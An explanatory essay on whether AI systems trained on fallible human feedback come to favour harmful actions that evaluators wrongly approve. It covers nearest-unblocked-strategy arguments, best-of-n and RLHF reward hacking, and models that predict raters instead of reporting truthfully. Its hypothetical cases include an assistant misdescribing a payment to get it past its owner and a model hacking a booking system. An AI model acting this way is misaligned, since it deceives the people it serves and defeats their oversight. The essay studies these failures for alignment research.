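# Whether AI systems optimise for harmful actions that users fail to label as bad

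## What it means to optimise for mislabelled actions

When an AI system acts for a user, the user usually rules out some actions and the system chooses among the rest. No user judges perfectly, so the rest will include some actions that the user would have ruled out with more time or better information. An old question in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, is whether a capable system would take such actions only occasionally or concentrate on them. This concern belongs to a wider family of failures, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses the outcome its author intended. By 2020 they had collected around 60 examples. In several of these a programmer wrote the reward badly, whereas here the faulty specification is the user's judgement.

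Suppose an assistant has access to a household's bank account and email, and the owner has told it to cut the bills. Every Sunday it lists what it could do, the owner strikes out whatever he dislikes, and the assistant picks from what remains. One Sunday the list includes stopping a payment of £31 a month to a company whose name he doesn't recognise. The payment is for the buildings insurance, but he takes it for an old subscription and leaves the option on the list.

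### Labels and how they go wrong

The owner's verdict on an action is its *label*, in this simple case "bad" or "not bad". Whoever or whatever gives the verdict is the *evaluator*: the owner himself, a paid rater at the company that built the assistant, or a model that imitates either of them. A *mislabelled action* is one that is bad by the user's own informed standards but that the evaluator has judged not bad. The words "own informed standards" matter. An owner who knows perfectly well what the £31 buys, and would rather have the money, has made a choice that other people may think foolish. He has not mislabelled anything. (The opposite mistake, striking out a harmless saving, costs the household a little money and plays no part in what follows.)

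The *false pass rate* is the share of bad actions that the evaluator judges not bad. Suppose the assistant could take 200 actions, 40 of them bad, and the owner strikes out 30 of the 40. His false pass rate is 10 in 40, or 25%. Many papers call this the false positive rate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024), for instance, defines it as how often people judge wrong outputs to be correct.

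If the owner rules out nothing else, 170 actions remain and 10 of them are bad. An assistant that chose at random from the 170 would pick a bad one about once in 17 choices. A system optimises for mislabelled actions when it picks them clearly more often than this baseline because its training or its way of choosing favours them.

An evaluator's false pass rate depends on which bad actions he sees and how they look to him. The same owner might catch the insurance on a list of bare company names but miss it on a list that gives a plausible reason beside each item. When Wen and colleagues compared evaluators' errors on two models, they computed the rate only on questions that both models had got wrong, so that both figures would rest on the same questions.

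One ordinary reason for a wrong label is that the evaluator can't see the relevant fact. Krakovna and colleagues recount a simulation in which people judged, through a camera, whether a robot hand was grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. Even careful evaluators couldn't have told the difference from the image. The owner who sees a company name and an amount is in much the same position.

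Raters also have little time. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that raters are often paid per example, which encourages them to hurry. In one task set by Wen and colleagues, evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which is more than almost anyone can read in that time.

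More time doesn't always help, because some work is too hard for the person checking it. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people looking for errors in a model's summaries missed over half of the critical ones, even with no time limit. A property owner could read every page of a cheaper insurance policy and still not notice that it doesn't cover subsidence.

Persuasion differs from all of these because the system's own output causes the mistake. If the assistant's list describes the £31 as "unused legacy subscription", it has steered the owner. Whether training rewards such steering depends partly on how easy it is. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues that even a system that directly optimises human feedback has little incentive to change people whom its outputs barely affect, while a system that can influence people easily will often have one. Casper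 and colleagues class haste and a partial view as causes that better methods could reasonably address within present training. They class tasks too hard to judge, and evaluators whom a model can mislead, as fundamental, meaning that a full solution would require a different kind of training.

An *unlabelled action* is one that the evaluator has never considered, and that a default-allow rule ("anything I haven't struck out, you may do") treats as not bad. For example, the assistant might falsely tell the insurer that the house has a monitored burglar alarm. The premium falls, but the insurer may refuse the next claim. It never occurred to the owner that he would have to forbid this. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar case on a larger scale, in which the designers of a traffic-routing system assume without noticing that the infrastructure has no software bugs to exploit. They call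 such assumptions details that "simply never occurred to the designer".

The distinction matters in practice because a slower and better-informed owner would catch more mislabelled actions, but reading the Sunday list more carefully wouldn't help with actions that aren't on it.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes this problem formally. An agent A produces an action y, and an overseer B gives it a reward B(y), but B cares about another quantity, U(y). Suppose B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, which roughly means that A knows nothing that would let it predict B's errors. Then, from A's point of view, maximising B(y) is the same as maximising U(y). For example, an assistant that can't tell which payments the owner will misread can do no better than propose what looks best. Once it can tell, or once something in its training has already separated the misread payments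 from the others, maximising B(y) is no longer the same as maximising U(y). Arbital adds that efficiency is hard to achieve even when the overseer is smarter than the agent.

### Four ways to the cancelled policy

An assistant may cancel the insurance by chance, because it is working down the approved list and the insurance is on it. A human bookkeeper with the same list could make the same mistake. Such errors occur at about the baseline rate and become less common as the owner's labels improve.

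The assistant may also cancel the insurance because *selection* favoured doing so. Selection is any process that keeps some actions or policies and drops others according to a score. Say the company tries out many versions of the assistant, scores each by the money it saved and the complaints that arrived within a month, and keeps the best. Cancelling insurance scores very well on both, since pipes seldom burst in the first month. So the process keeps versions with some habit that leads to such cancellations, perhaps stopping any payment that no recent email mentions. Those versions need not contain any internal representation of the owner or his blind spots.

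A third assistant does represent them. Before acting, it runs an *internal search*, comparing possible actions and choosing the one that best meets some criterion. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* treats roughly this process as the intuitive mark of a goal-directed agent. The assistant predicts how the owner will react to each candidate and discards those he would strike out. It can do damage without aiming at harm. It could rank candidates purely by savings and use the prediction as a filter, in which case the insurance would come near the top because it saves £31 a month, more than the assistant can get off the phone bill. Or it could rank candidates only by how likely the owner is to let them pass.

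Finally, a designer may have deliberately made passing the owner's review the assistant's target. The company could build the assistant to take whichever action its model of the owner predicts he will rate highest. Alignment researchers have proposed something close to this as a safety measure, called approval-directed agents. A less scrupulous company that takes a cut of each saving could tune its product towards cancellations that customers don't query. Only this second company is trying to exploit the owner's mistakes. The first uses his approval as a stand-in for his interests, but its target still includes any harmful actions he would mistakenly rate highly.

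A concentration on labelling errors is *emergent* if nobody asked for it. This includes concentration from selection, and from internal search when no designer specified a search for actions that will pass. If a designer did specify one, the concentration is *by design*. Chance produces no concentration, so neither term applies. Real systems mix these routes, since a designer picks a score, training selects for it, and the resulting system may or may not search.

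"Deliberate" can describe either the designer or the system, so it is ambiguous to use "emergent" to mean "not deliberate", as people often do. The company that takes a cut of each saving acts deliberately even if its product is only a table of payments that people tend to overlook. An assistant that works out what its owner will miss also acts deliberately, though its designers may neither know nor approve. In the legal context, *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that an AI system can have an intention to manipulate that derives from its designer's, as with a platform built to hold people longer than they want to stay, but that this is more complicated when the system acts autonomously from its designer. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, take up a definition on which a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning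 about how that behaviour affects some objective. By that definition, the assistant with the internal search intends to get the cancellation past its owner, unlike the assistant with the lucky habit.

Experimenters use the words in another way. Wen and colleagues define sophistry as output that misleads evaluators into approving wrong answers. They call it "intended" or "unintended" according to the intentions of the people running the training. If those people used ordinary rewards, data and prompts, the sophistry counts as unintended, whatever goes on inside the model.

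### Where the selection comes from in practice

Few companies could ask a person to judge every output during training, so they train a *reward model* to predict human ratings and score outputs instead. In the usual method, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), raters choose the better of two responses to the same request. The developer takes a pretrained language model, replaces its final layer with one that outputs a single number r, and adjusts the model until its scores fit the raters' choices. The standard assumption is that a rater prefers response A to response B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Only the difference between the scores matters, so equal scores always give 50% and a lead of 2 always gives about 88%.

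A label here is therefore a comparison rather than a flat "bad", but an error in it has the same effect. If raters prefer the tidy report that leaves out the lapsed insurance, that report gets the higher score. For this reason, Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities: what the developers want, what people with limited time approve, and what the reward model predicts, which has the weaknesses of the second. Unlike the owner with his Sunday list, the reward model also scores every possible action, including those no rater ever thought about. An unlabelled action thus gets a guessed label, which may be a poor guess.

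Casper and colleagues divide *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, into three steps: collect human judgements of a model's outputs, fit a reward model to them, and adjust the original model to produce outputs the reward model scores highly. Selection happens in the third step, when the model writes many responses and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of getting better at the task.

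In *best-of-n*, a model drafts n outputs, say 16 plans for the household's bills. A reward model scores each, and the system uses the one with the highest score. The drafting model gets no further training, so any pull towards the owner's blind spots comes from the selection.

Researchers hold four main views about what follows from this mechanism. The first is that any sufficiently strong search will find the user's errors, whatever its purpose. The second is that training on fallible labels is enough, even if the system itself does no search. The third is that the fault lies in making approval the goal. The fourth is that a system that is helpful in the right way should avoid the errors. Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) is the main early statement of this fourth view, and it uses "corrigible" to describe a system that keeps its users informed and able to correct it. Experiments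 can test three points on which the views differ. They can test whether trained models learn to get bad work approved, whether a system that does so is aiming at the errors or has only been selected for them, and whether changes to training or labelling remove the incentive.

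## The view that a strong search will find the user's errors

Suppose the owner learns what the £31 was for, restores the insurance and forbids the assistant to cancel it again. If the assistant still ranks its options by savings, its next choice may be to insure the house for a tenth of its value. The owner hasn't forbidden this, and it saves nearly as much money while leaving the family nearly as exposed.

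Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, named this pattern the *nearest unblocked strategy*. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the general case, in which a system's criterion ranks some option X highest and its programmers add a penalty that they think excludes X and everything like it. The new top-ranked option may then be the one most similar to X that doesn't trigger the penalty. This can happen even if the system doesn't resent the ban or represent its purpose, because whatever made X rank highest usually applies to similar options too.

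### One ban at a time

Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. When its programmers give it more computing power, it comes to understand the world better, and its options now include giving people heroin. The programmers notice the plan in time and subtract 100 points from any outcome in which the AI administers heroin. The AI then plans to give people cocaine instead. The programmers penalise every drug on the current schedule of prohibited drugs, and the AI starts planning research into a new drug that isn't on the schedule.

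The programmers eventually broaden the ban to cover the AI forcibly administering any psychoactive drug, so the AI plans a separate machine to do it. They extend the ban to all machines, and the AI plans to pay people instead. They then extend it to anyone who gives people happiness-producing drugs against their will, with an adjustment so that the AI won't try to shut the better parts of psychiatric hospitals. The AI plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. When the programmers penalise that too, the AI goes back to the landladies' rubbish.

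All seems well until the AI is too capable for anyone to edit it if it resists. It then finds that it could alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates, and look after the twitching bodies.

Each ban in this story works as worded, but the AI's goal stays the same while its range of options keeps growing, so most of the dangerous plans are unlabelled when they first appear. The story also makes the optimistic assumption that the programmers catch every plan but the last before it happens. Arbital accepts that even the last plan might do no harm if the AI kept checking new kinds of plan with its users and didn't deceive them, but advises against relying on this.

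The argument has three preconditions. The system must be conducting a search, so that when one option is blocked it can find another that meets the same criterion. The domain must also be too rich for anyone to list every close variant of a forbidden option. In noughts and crosses, a programmer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square is equivalent to it. Nobody can do this for ways of making people feel euphoric. Finally, the system must lack an exact definition of what its users value. Chess is also a rich domain, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its programmers don't have to keep correcting the definition.

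Yudkowsky compares the pattern to how businesses respond to laws. When a government outlaws a profitable practice, businesses that expect no penalty for obeying only the letter of the law often move to the closest legal alternative.

Yudkowsky doubts that programmers could solve the problem by telling the AI to make people happy without doing anything awful, instead of listing drugs. His reason is the *complexity of value*, the thesis that what humans care about has no short description. He compares "awful" to "poisonous", a single word that corresponds to a very complicated region in the space of possible molecules. "Awful" would be at least as hard to spell out. If so, a set of examples that people have marked "not this kind of thing" is unlikely to cover every way a plan can go wrong, and the system will find the uncovered ways each time its options expand. He concludes that an AI should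 work within a space of approved strategies instead of considering everything that nobody has yet banned.

### Learning the rule behind the bans

In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, asks whether a system could learn more from each ban than the specific act it forbids. In his example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase. Its owner adds the rule "don't break any white vases", and the robot breaks a blue one. The owner then adds rules about blue, red and mauve-turquoise vases. A better robot would treat the rules as evidence of the general behaviour the owner wants to prevent. Armstrong points out that even the first rule requires some learning of this sort, since the robot has to recognise white vases in every room and every light.

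He hoped the method would generalise much further. Given "don't break vases", "don't vacuum the cat", "don't use bleach on paintings" and "don't obey human orders when the human is drunk", a system might infer that it shouldn't imprison small children. He worried that the system might learn "manipulate the human" instead. A robot that hides the pieces of a broken vase also stops its owner from adding rules.

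One commenter under the post argued that neural networks tend to find simple rules before complicated ones, and that "don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases". Another replied that this helps only when the rule people want is the simpler one. If people deliver rewards by pressing a button, the simplest rule that fits the data may be that reward comes from the button. Armstrong agreed and said he no longer really stood by the post. A third commenter thought the whole problem was artificial, because a child whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that he may break blue ones.

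The third commenter's point has become stronger since then. A present-day language model has been trained on a great deal of text about what people object to, and it can easily state the rule behind Armstrong's four bans. Yudkowsky's argument about labelled examples assumes that the bans must convey all of human value by themselves, but with such a model they don't have to. However, a system can state a rule without using it to rank its options. The assistant may be able to explain why families need insurance and still sort the Sunday list by pounds saved.

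Another participant cited Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote and used to design fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to keep a minimum tonnage out of battle as fuel tenders. One of Eurisko's heuristics led it to use warships as the tenders, so that whenever a front-line ship took moderate damage, a fresh one from the rear could replace it. The rules explicitly allowed this swap, though players had previously used it only in desperation. From 1982 the tournament's directors made the swap slower. By Lenat's account, the rule changes opened more loopholes than they closed, including one that let a fleet sink its own damaged ships so that they wouldn't slow it down.

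Eurisko is a real example of a search moving from a blocked option to new ones. But it was the directors' rules that failed, and Lenat, the program's user, got the victory he wanted. He also took part in the search, since by his account the heuristic "caused us to consider" the warships. So the case supports the claim about bans better than it supports claims about a user's own errors.

A recent experiment comes closer to the cycle of patches. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trains language models against a reward model and adds penalties one by one as undesirable patterns turn up. Without penalties, a creative-writing model came to use the word "galactic" in almost every story, whatever the prompt. With penalties, one undesirable pattern still grew just as it had without them, until a penalty explicitly covered it. That fits Yudkowsky's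 story, since the earlier penalties gave no protection against the new pattern. But patching did reduce the problem overall in this case. On a counselling task, the average reply showed more than four of the undesirable patterns without penalties and fewer than two with them. The model's abilities weren't growing, though, in the way that Yudkowsky's argument supposes.

### How often the best approved plan is a bad one

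Bans are systematic, but a similar result follows when the user judges every plan separately and makes only random mistakes. Suppose the assistant has 10,000 possible plans for the household and 100 of them are bad. The owner reviews them all, passing every good plan and independently passing each bad one with probability 5%. About 5 bad plans get through, along with 9,900 good ones. An assistant that chose at random from these would choose a bad plan about once in 2,000 choices.

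Now suppose that the assistant takes the approved plan that saves the most money, and that the 100 bad plans are the 100 that save the most. It will choose a good plan only if the owner has caught all 100 bad ones, which has probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. It therefore picks a bad plan about 99.4% of the time. The owner is as careful as before, and only the assistant's way of choosing has changed.

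Better judgement helps, but a larger search can cancel the gain. If the owner cuts his false pass rate to 0.5%, the best approved plan is still bad 39% of the time. If the assistant then produces ten times as many plans, with the same proportion of bad ones and the bad ones again ranked highest, the owner has 1,000 bad plans to catch and the figure returns to 99%.

People who hold this view therefore expect the problem to grow as systems become more capable. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for MIRI, Rogero (2026) argues that recent evidence shows more capable models exploiting their measures of success in more sophisticated ways. MIRI has long argued for this conclusion, and more sophisticated exploits aren't necessarily more frequent. A more capable assistant would also think of more good plans, some of which might save more than any of the bad ones.

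This last possibility matters because the result depends on where the bad plans rank. If they are scattered at random, taking the best approved plan is no more dangerous than picking an approved plan at random. If they are all at the bottom, the assistant never reaches them. If k bad plans save more than the best good plan, and the false pass rate is f, the chance of a bad choice is 1 − (1 − f)^k. This chance is zero when a good plan ranks first, because k is then zero. When f is 5%, 14 such bad plans are enough to make a bad choice more likely than not.

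So the errors dominate when what makes an action bad also raises the score that the system maximises. Cancelling the insurance meets this condition, because the saving comes from giving up the protection. Haggling over the phone bill doesn't, because honest ways to haggle save almost as much as any bad ways, such as lying about a rival offer.

The independence of the errors matters too. If all 100 bad plans are versions of one trick, and the owner either sees through every version or through none, the chance of a bad choice is only 5%. With 20 different tricks it is 64%. Most real sets of plans probably lie between one trick and a hundred. (Errors that follow a pattern which a system could learn are a separate matter, and they belong to the second view.)

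### The ceiling on best-of-n

Best-of-n is the simplest search in practical use. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) analyses how false passes affect it when the evaluator only passes or fails each draft and the system picks at random among those that pass.

Let p be the share of drafts that are good, f the false pass rate, and m the share of good drafts that the evaluator wrongly rejects. Any one draft is good and passes with probability p(1 − m). It is bad and passes with probability (1 − p)f. As n grows, it becomes almost certain that at least one draft passes. The system then picks from the passing drafts, and the chance that its pick is good approaches

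p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f].

If the evaluator never rejects a good draft, this is p / [p + (1 − p)f], which is below 1 whenever f is above zero. More drafts can't raise it, because the drafts that pass contain the same proportion of good and bad in every new batch. Suppose a fifth of the drafts are good and the evaluator passes a tenth of the bad ones. One draft gives a good result 20% of the time, four give 52% and sixteen give 71%, which is also the ceiling, so a thousand drafts would do no better.

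Wrong rejections have a different effect. Suppose that the evaluator never passes a bad draft but rejects half of the good ones. Only one draft in ten passes, and each of them is good. With 50 drafts, the chance that at least one passes is over 99%, and it approaches 100% as more are generated. Rejecting a good draft only delays the system until another good one passes. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false passes cap performance, while wrong rejections only delay it. Strictly, wrong rejections only cause delay when there are no false passes. If the evaluator in the first example also rejected half of the good drafts, the ceiling would drop from 71% to 56%, because the same number of bad drafts would pass alongside fewer good ones.

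The ceiling that false passes put on the success rate hardly matters when the number of drafts, n, is small. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that false passes can lower the success rate by at most n times the average false-pass rate. If an evaluator passes one wrong answer in a thousand, the success rate with ten drafts falls by at most one percentage point.

On difficult tasks, a larger share of passing answers are wrong, because p is small and good passes are scarce. Suppose an evaluator passes 1% of wrong answers. If the model solves a problem half of the time, about 1% of the passing answers are wrong. If it solves the problem once in a hundred tries, half of them are wrong, and if it solves it once in a thousand, 91% are. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this relation for mathematical problems and tests it. Human experts re-marked samples of passing answers, and the share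 of false passes was higher on problems where the model had needed more attempts. An owner who demands that the assistant cut his bills by 80% is setting a problem of this kind. There may be no honest way to do it, in which case any plan that seems to succeed is a false pass.

Agrawal and colleagues also retrained a model that scores each step of a mathematical argument, using comparisons between correct steps and plausible wrong ones. On a test set, its false pass rate fell from 69% to 47%, while its rate of wrong rejections rose from 4% to 13%. Best-of-n then found correct answers more often. One would expect this from the theorem, but the experiment isn't a direct test of it, because the drafts were combined in a weighted vote instead of one being picked at random, and the retraining may have improved the scores in other ways.

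The ceiling is also a much weaker result than the 99.4% above. A system that picks at random among passing drafts chooses bad ones at exactly the baseline rate, so it isn't optimising for mislabelled actions. In the household example, the formula returns the 0.05%. As long as the evaluator passes good drafts more often than bad ones, drawing more drafts can make the result worse only if the system ranks those that pass. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* notes that many systems do this by submitting the highest-scoring candidate.

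### When stronger selection lowers quality

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a simple example. A model can give three outputs, which are acceptable to the user with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Before any training on human preferences, it gives each of the first two 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time. The reward model puts 60% of its weight on acceptability and 40% on an irrelevant feature, perhaps a reassuring tone, on which the outputs score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The rewards are therefore 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the output least likely to be acceptable has the highest reward, by a small margin.

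RLHF with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model has a known solution, which multiplies the original probability of each output by e^(r/λ), where r is the reward and λ is the weight of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller λ means stronger selection. Gans reports that average acceptability is 0.743 for the starting model and approaches 0.4 as λ goes to zero. The formula gives the values in between.

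| Strength of selection (1/λ) | Average reward | Share of the worst output | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.552 | 2% | 0.743 |
| 10 | 0.594 | 4% | 0.824 |
| 29 | 0.619 | 7% | 0.862 |
| 100 | 0.625 | 23% | 0.784 |
| 200 | 0.634 | 69% | 0.555 |
| 300 | 0.639 | 94% | 0.429 |

Selection helps at first because it removes the mediocre second output, whose reward is far below the others. Acceptability peaks at about 0.86 at a strength of 29, when that output is almost gone. After that, selection mostly shifts probability from the best output to the worst. The worst output becomes more likely than the best at a strength of about 160, and by 300 the model almost always produces the worst output.

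Between 29 and 300, the average reward rises by only 0.02 while acceptability falls by half. A developer who watched only the reward would see slow but steady progress. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that in real systems, too, true quality may start to fall before the measured score stops improving.

Best-of-n on the same three outputs soon gets worse as the number of drafts grows, because it picks the worst output whenever the batch contains it. Average acceptability is 0.84 with four drafts and 0.76 with sixteen. With nineteen, it is lower than with no selection.

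The example is invented, and small changes to its numbers can reverse the result. If the worst output scored 0.9 on the irrelevant feature instead of 1.0, its reward would be 0.60 and the best output would rank first. Stronger selection would then lead to the best output in the long run. As with the household plans, the result depends on which option ranks first. With three outputs, a bad one may or may not rank first. Yudkowsky's argument is about systems that choose among an enormous number of options, where it takes only one bad option with an inflated score to displace a good one from first place.

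### Why harmful plans might score highest

The examples have assumed that bad plans score well. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a reason to expect this. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so once they are fully used, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a system an objective that rises with some of these attributes and leaves out at least one. The system then raises this objective as high as the limits allow, and nobody ever revises it.

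Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the system's objective ends up at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if one were higher, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes. That would increase the objective, so the world can't have settled yet.

An attribute at its floor needn't be a disaster, since the floor may be quite comfortable. The second theorem states when it is one. However low a level of welfare one picks, the system will eventually bring the person down to that level or below it if the omitted attribute's floor is low enough. This holds for every such incomplete objective if and only if, for every level of welfare, the feasible states that give the person at least that much welfare form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, changing the world far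 enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or unpleasant. Diminishing returns are one way to meet the condition. If each extra pound is worth less to the family than the last, at some point no saving is worth any more lost protection.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a service that recommends content. Its designers want to maximise the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The best arrangement gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only the sum of revenue and engagement quality gives those two about 7.1 each and the others nothing, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, the total for all four attributes rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it started, whichever two attributes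 the objective includes.

This links a plan's badness to its rank, which the arithmetic did not do. The owner passes a bad plan because he doesn't see or count something, such as the cover behind the £31. The assistant can give up what he doesn't count to get more of what he does. When the two compete for the same resources, the same neglect that makes a plan bad gives it an advantage in the ranking.

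However, the theorem concerns an incomplete objective, and it doesn't include a user who examines individual plans and vetoes some of them. It also doesn't establish how soon the harm comes. In the recommendation example, a system that stopped after the early steps would leave everyone better off. Harm is no longer guaranteed if the system can leave the omitted attributes alone, or if the person keeps revising the objective as the world changes.

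In the comments under Arbital's page, Christiano accepted most of Yudkowsky's argument but denied that it describes anything worth building. A system that maximises X while avoiding a list of bad solutions looked "totally doomed" to him. He expected sensible developers to see this and build systems that don't maximise an explicitly defined goal. Yudkowsky suggested that their real disagreement was over whether advanced systems will "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". He thought they would, and expected even Christiano's approval-directed agents to do so once somebody had specified their design in enough detail.

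## The view that training on fallible labels is enough

Suppose Christiano is right and nobody builds a system that maximises anything. The household assistant could still come to concentrate on its owner's errors, because the company trained it on people's verdicts and some of those verdicts were wrong. On this view, systematic errors in the labels are enough to produce this result, even if the designer has no bad intentions and the assistant does no internal search.

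### How a wrong approval spreads

In a talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024), a safety researcher at Google DeepMind gives the example of a user who asks a model to book a table at a full restaurant. The model hacks the booking system and puts the user's name on somebody else's reservation. The user sees that she has a table and gives a thumbs up, which she wouldn't have done if she had known about the hack.

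*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used training method in which the model writes several responses to one request. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes eight responses, and the user approves only the hack and a phone call that secured a table somebody had just cancelled. She rejects the other six, some of which honestly report that the restaurant is full. With scores of 1 and 0, both approved responses get +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. The program then makes the steps in the approved responses more likely and the steps in the other six, including the honest reports, less likely. It cannot distinguish the hack from the phone call, because both have the same score.

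The effect extends beyond restaurants because the model uses the same internal weights for every request. An update that favours this hack will tend to favour similar moves when a hairdresser is full or a train has sold out. Users will reject such a move if they notice it and approve it otherwise, so later updates narrow the habit to the cases that people miss. Eli Tyre describes this as adverse selection in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (Tyre and Wentworth, 2023), a written dialogue between two alignment researchers. Because training reinforces the misrepresentations that raters miss, accidental slips can turn into sophisticated deception in the long run.

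After enough rounds, the model's behaviour will match the actions users don't label as bad, even though this process doesn't require it to represent the user. A model that can predict users' labels directly will score at least as well.

### Being right and predicting the label

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that learns to label pieces of code as correct or faulty by matching an engineer's verdicts. Suppose she is right about 950 of 1,000 pieces. Of her 50 mistakes, 40 involve a timing bug that appears only under heavy load, which she always misses. The other ten follow no pattern.

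A model that always gives the true answer matches the engineer 950 times, while a model that gives the answer it expects from her matches her 990 times. Neither can foresee her ten slips, so their answers differ only on the 40 timing bugs. Training therefore favours predicting the engineer over being right, and the second model gains its whole advantage by calling faulty code correct.

In 2021, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the general difficulty as the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, or how to train a capable system to report honestly what it knows, including things its trainers can't check. A fact is latent for someone who doesn't observe it directly. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that streams its camera and laser-scanner data to a person. Both receive the same data, but the person can't read the laser scans, so the drone may estimate an object's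 distance much more accurately. A trainer in that position can check the drone's answers only against her own best guess.

Such training could produce either a system that reports what it believes or one that reports what the evaluator would believe. Friedl and colleagues call the second an *evaluation simulator*. Christiano and his co-authors called it a human simulator, but the evaluator may itself be a model. The two systems get the same score wherever the evaluator is right, and the simulator scores higher wherever the evaluator makes predictable errors. An evaluation simulator asked whether the £31 payment is safe to stop would answer yes even if it had read the insurance policy.

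### Theorem 5.1

Friedl and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem. They represent the situation as a *causal influence diagram*, a graph with arrows from causes to effects and separate symbols for facts, decisions and rewards. In the code example, Y is whether the code is correct, E is the engineer's verdict, D is the model's answer and U is the reward, which is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise. Arrows run from D and E to U, but none runs directly from Y to U, because a trainer can't base the reward on a fact she doesn't know.

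The theorem relies on three definitions:

- An answer is *honest* if it is the value that the system itself considers most probable. It may still be false. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman gives an honest wrong decision.
- A system is *robustly capable* if its behaviour earns the highest possible expected reward under every change in how the facts come about. If a weather station's wind gauge jams at zero, for example, the system stops relying on it.
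- An evaluator makes *learnable mistakes* if, for some question in training, the most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth, given everything the system observes.

Suppose the model sees code with signs of a timing bug. Given those signs, there is a 95% chance that the code is faulty and an 80% chance that the engineer will pass it. The mistake is learnable because the code is probably faulty but the engineer will probably judge it correct. If she passed such code only 40% of the time, the mistake would not be learnable. When there are two possible answers and little doubt about the truth, a mistake is learnable only if the evaluator is wrong more often than right on some recognisable kind of case.

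Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable system is dishonest and, more specifically, an evaluation simulator. The proof relies on the reward depending only on matching the verdict. The best answer to the timing-bug question is therefore "correct", which earns 0.8 on average, compared with 0.2 for "faulty", and a robustly capable system gives the best answer. An earlier result of Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt shows that a system that does this well under so many changes must also have an accurate model of its environment. It therefore believes that the code is faulty but reports that it is correct.

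The argument depends mostly on assuming robust capability, which means that the system earns the highest possible reward for matching the evaluator. Given that assumption, it follows almost by definition that the system matches the evaluator, errors included. The theorem describes the result of perfect training, and doesn't establish whether real training reaches that result or how close it comes. It also doesn't imply that the system lies about everything, since a simulator and an honest system give the same answer wherever the evaluator's most probable verdict is true.

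For the step about belief, the proof cites another theorem, which assumes that the system's observations determine the truth. The statement of Theorem 5.1 doesn't mention this assumption. This omission is probably not serious, because a system with an accurate model would believe the most probable answer even if it couldn't be certain of it, which is all that honesty requires here.

The theorem also assumes that the system's answer affects nothing in the environment except its reward, which rules out persuasion. The assistant that gets a payment past the owner by describing it as an "unused legacy subscription" changes the owner's verdict, so the theorem doesn't cover it. However, a system that can change verdicts as well as predict them has more ways to win approval, so dropping the assumption is unlikely to make the system more honest.

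Training only on questions that the trainer is certain to judge correctly does not rule out simulation, according to Friedl and colleagues' Theorem 5.2. If all the training labels are right but the evaluator would err on some question outside training, honesty and simulation earn exactly the same reward during training. A method that looks only at how well the system performs may then produce either. The engineer might label every training example correctly and still get a model that predicts her judgments, which she would find out only when it passed some code with a fault too subtle for her to see. This result is weaker than Theorem 5.1, which shows that simulation is certain rather than just a risk.

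### Why random errors matter less

The ten slips in the code example did no harm, because no policy could gain from them. This is true of random errors in general. If errors depend only on whether the output is good, a good output receives an average reward of 1 − m and a bad one receives f, where f and m are again the rates of false passes and wrong rejections. The difference is 1 − f − m, compared with 1 for a perfect evaluator. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty checking in training, explains that random errors scale the training signal by 1 − f − m. Learning slows down, but it still goes in the right direction as long as f and m add up to less than 1.

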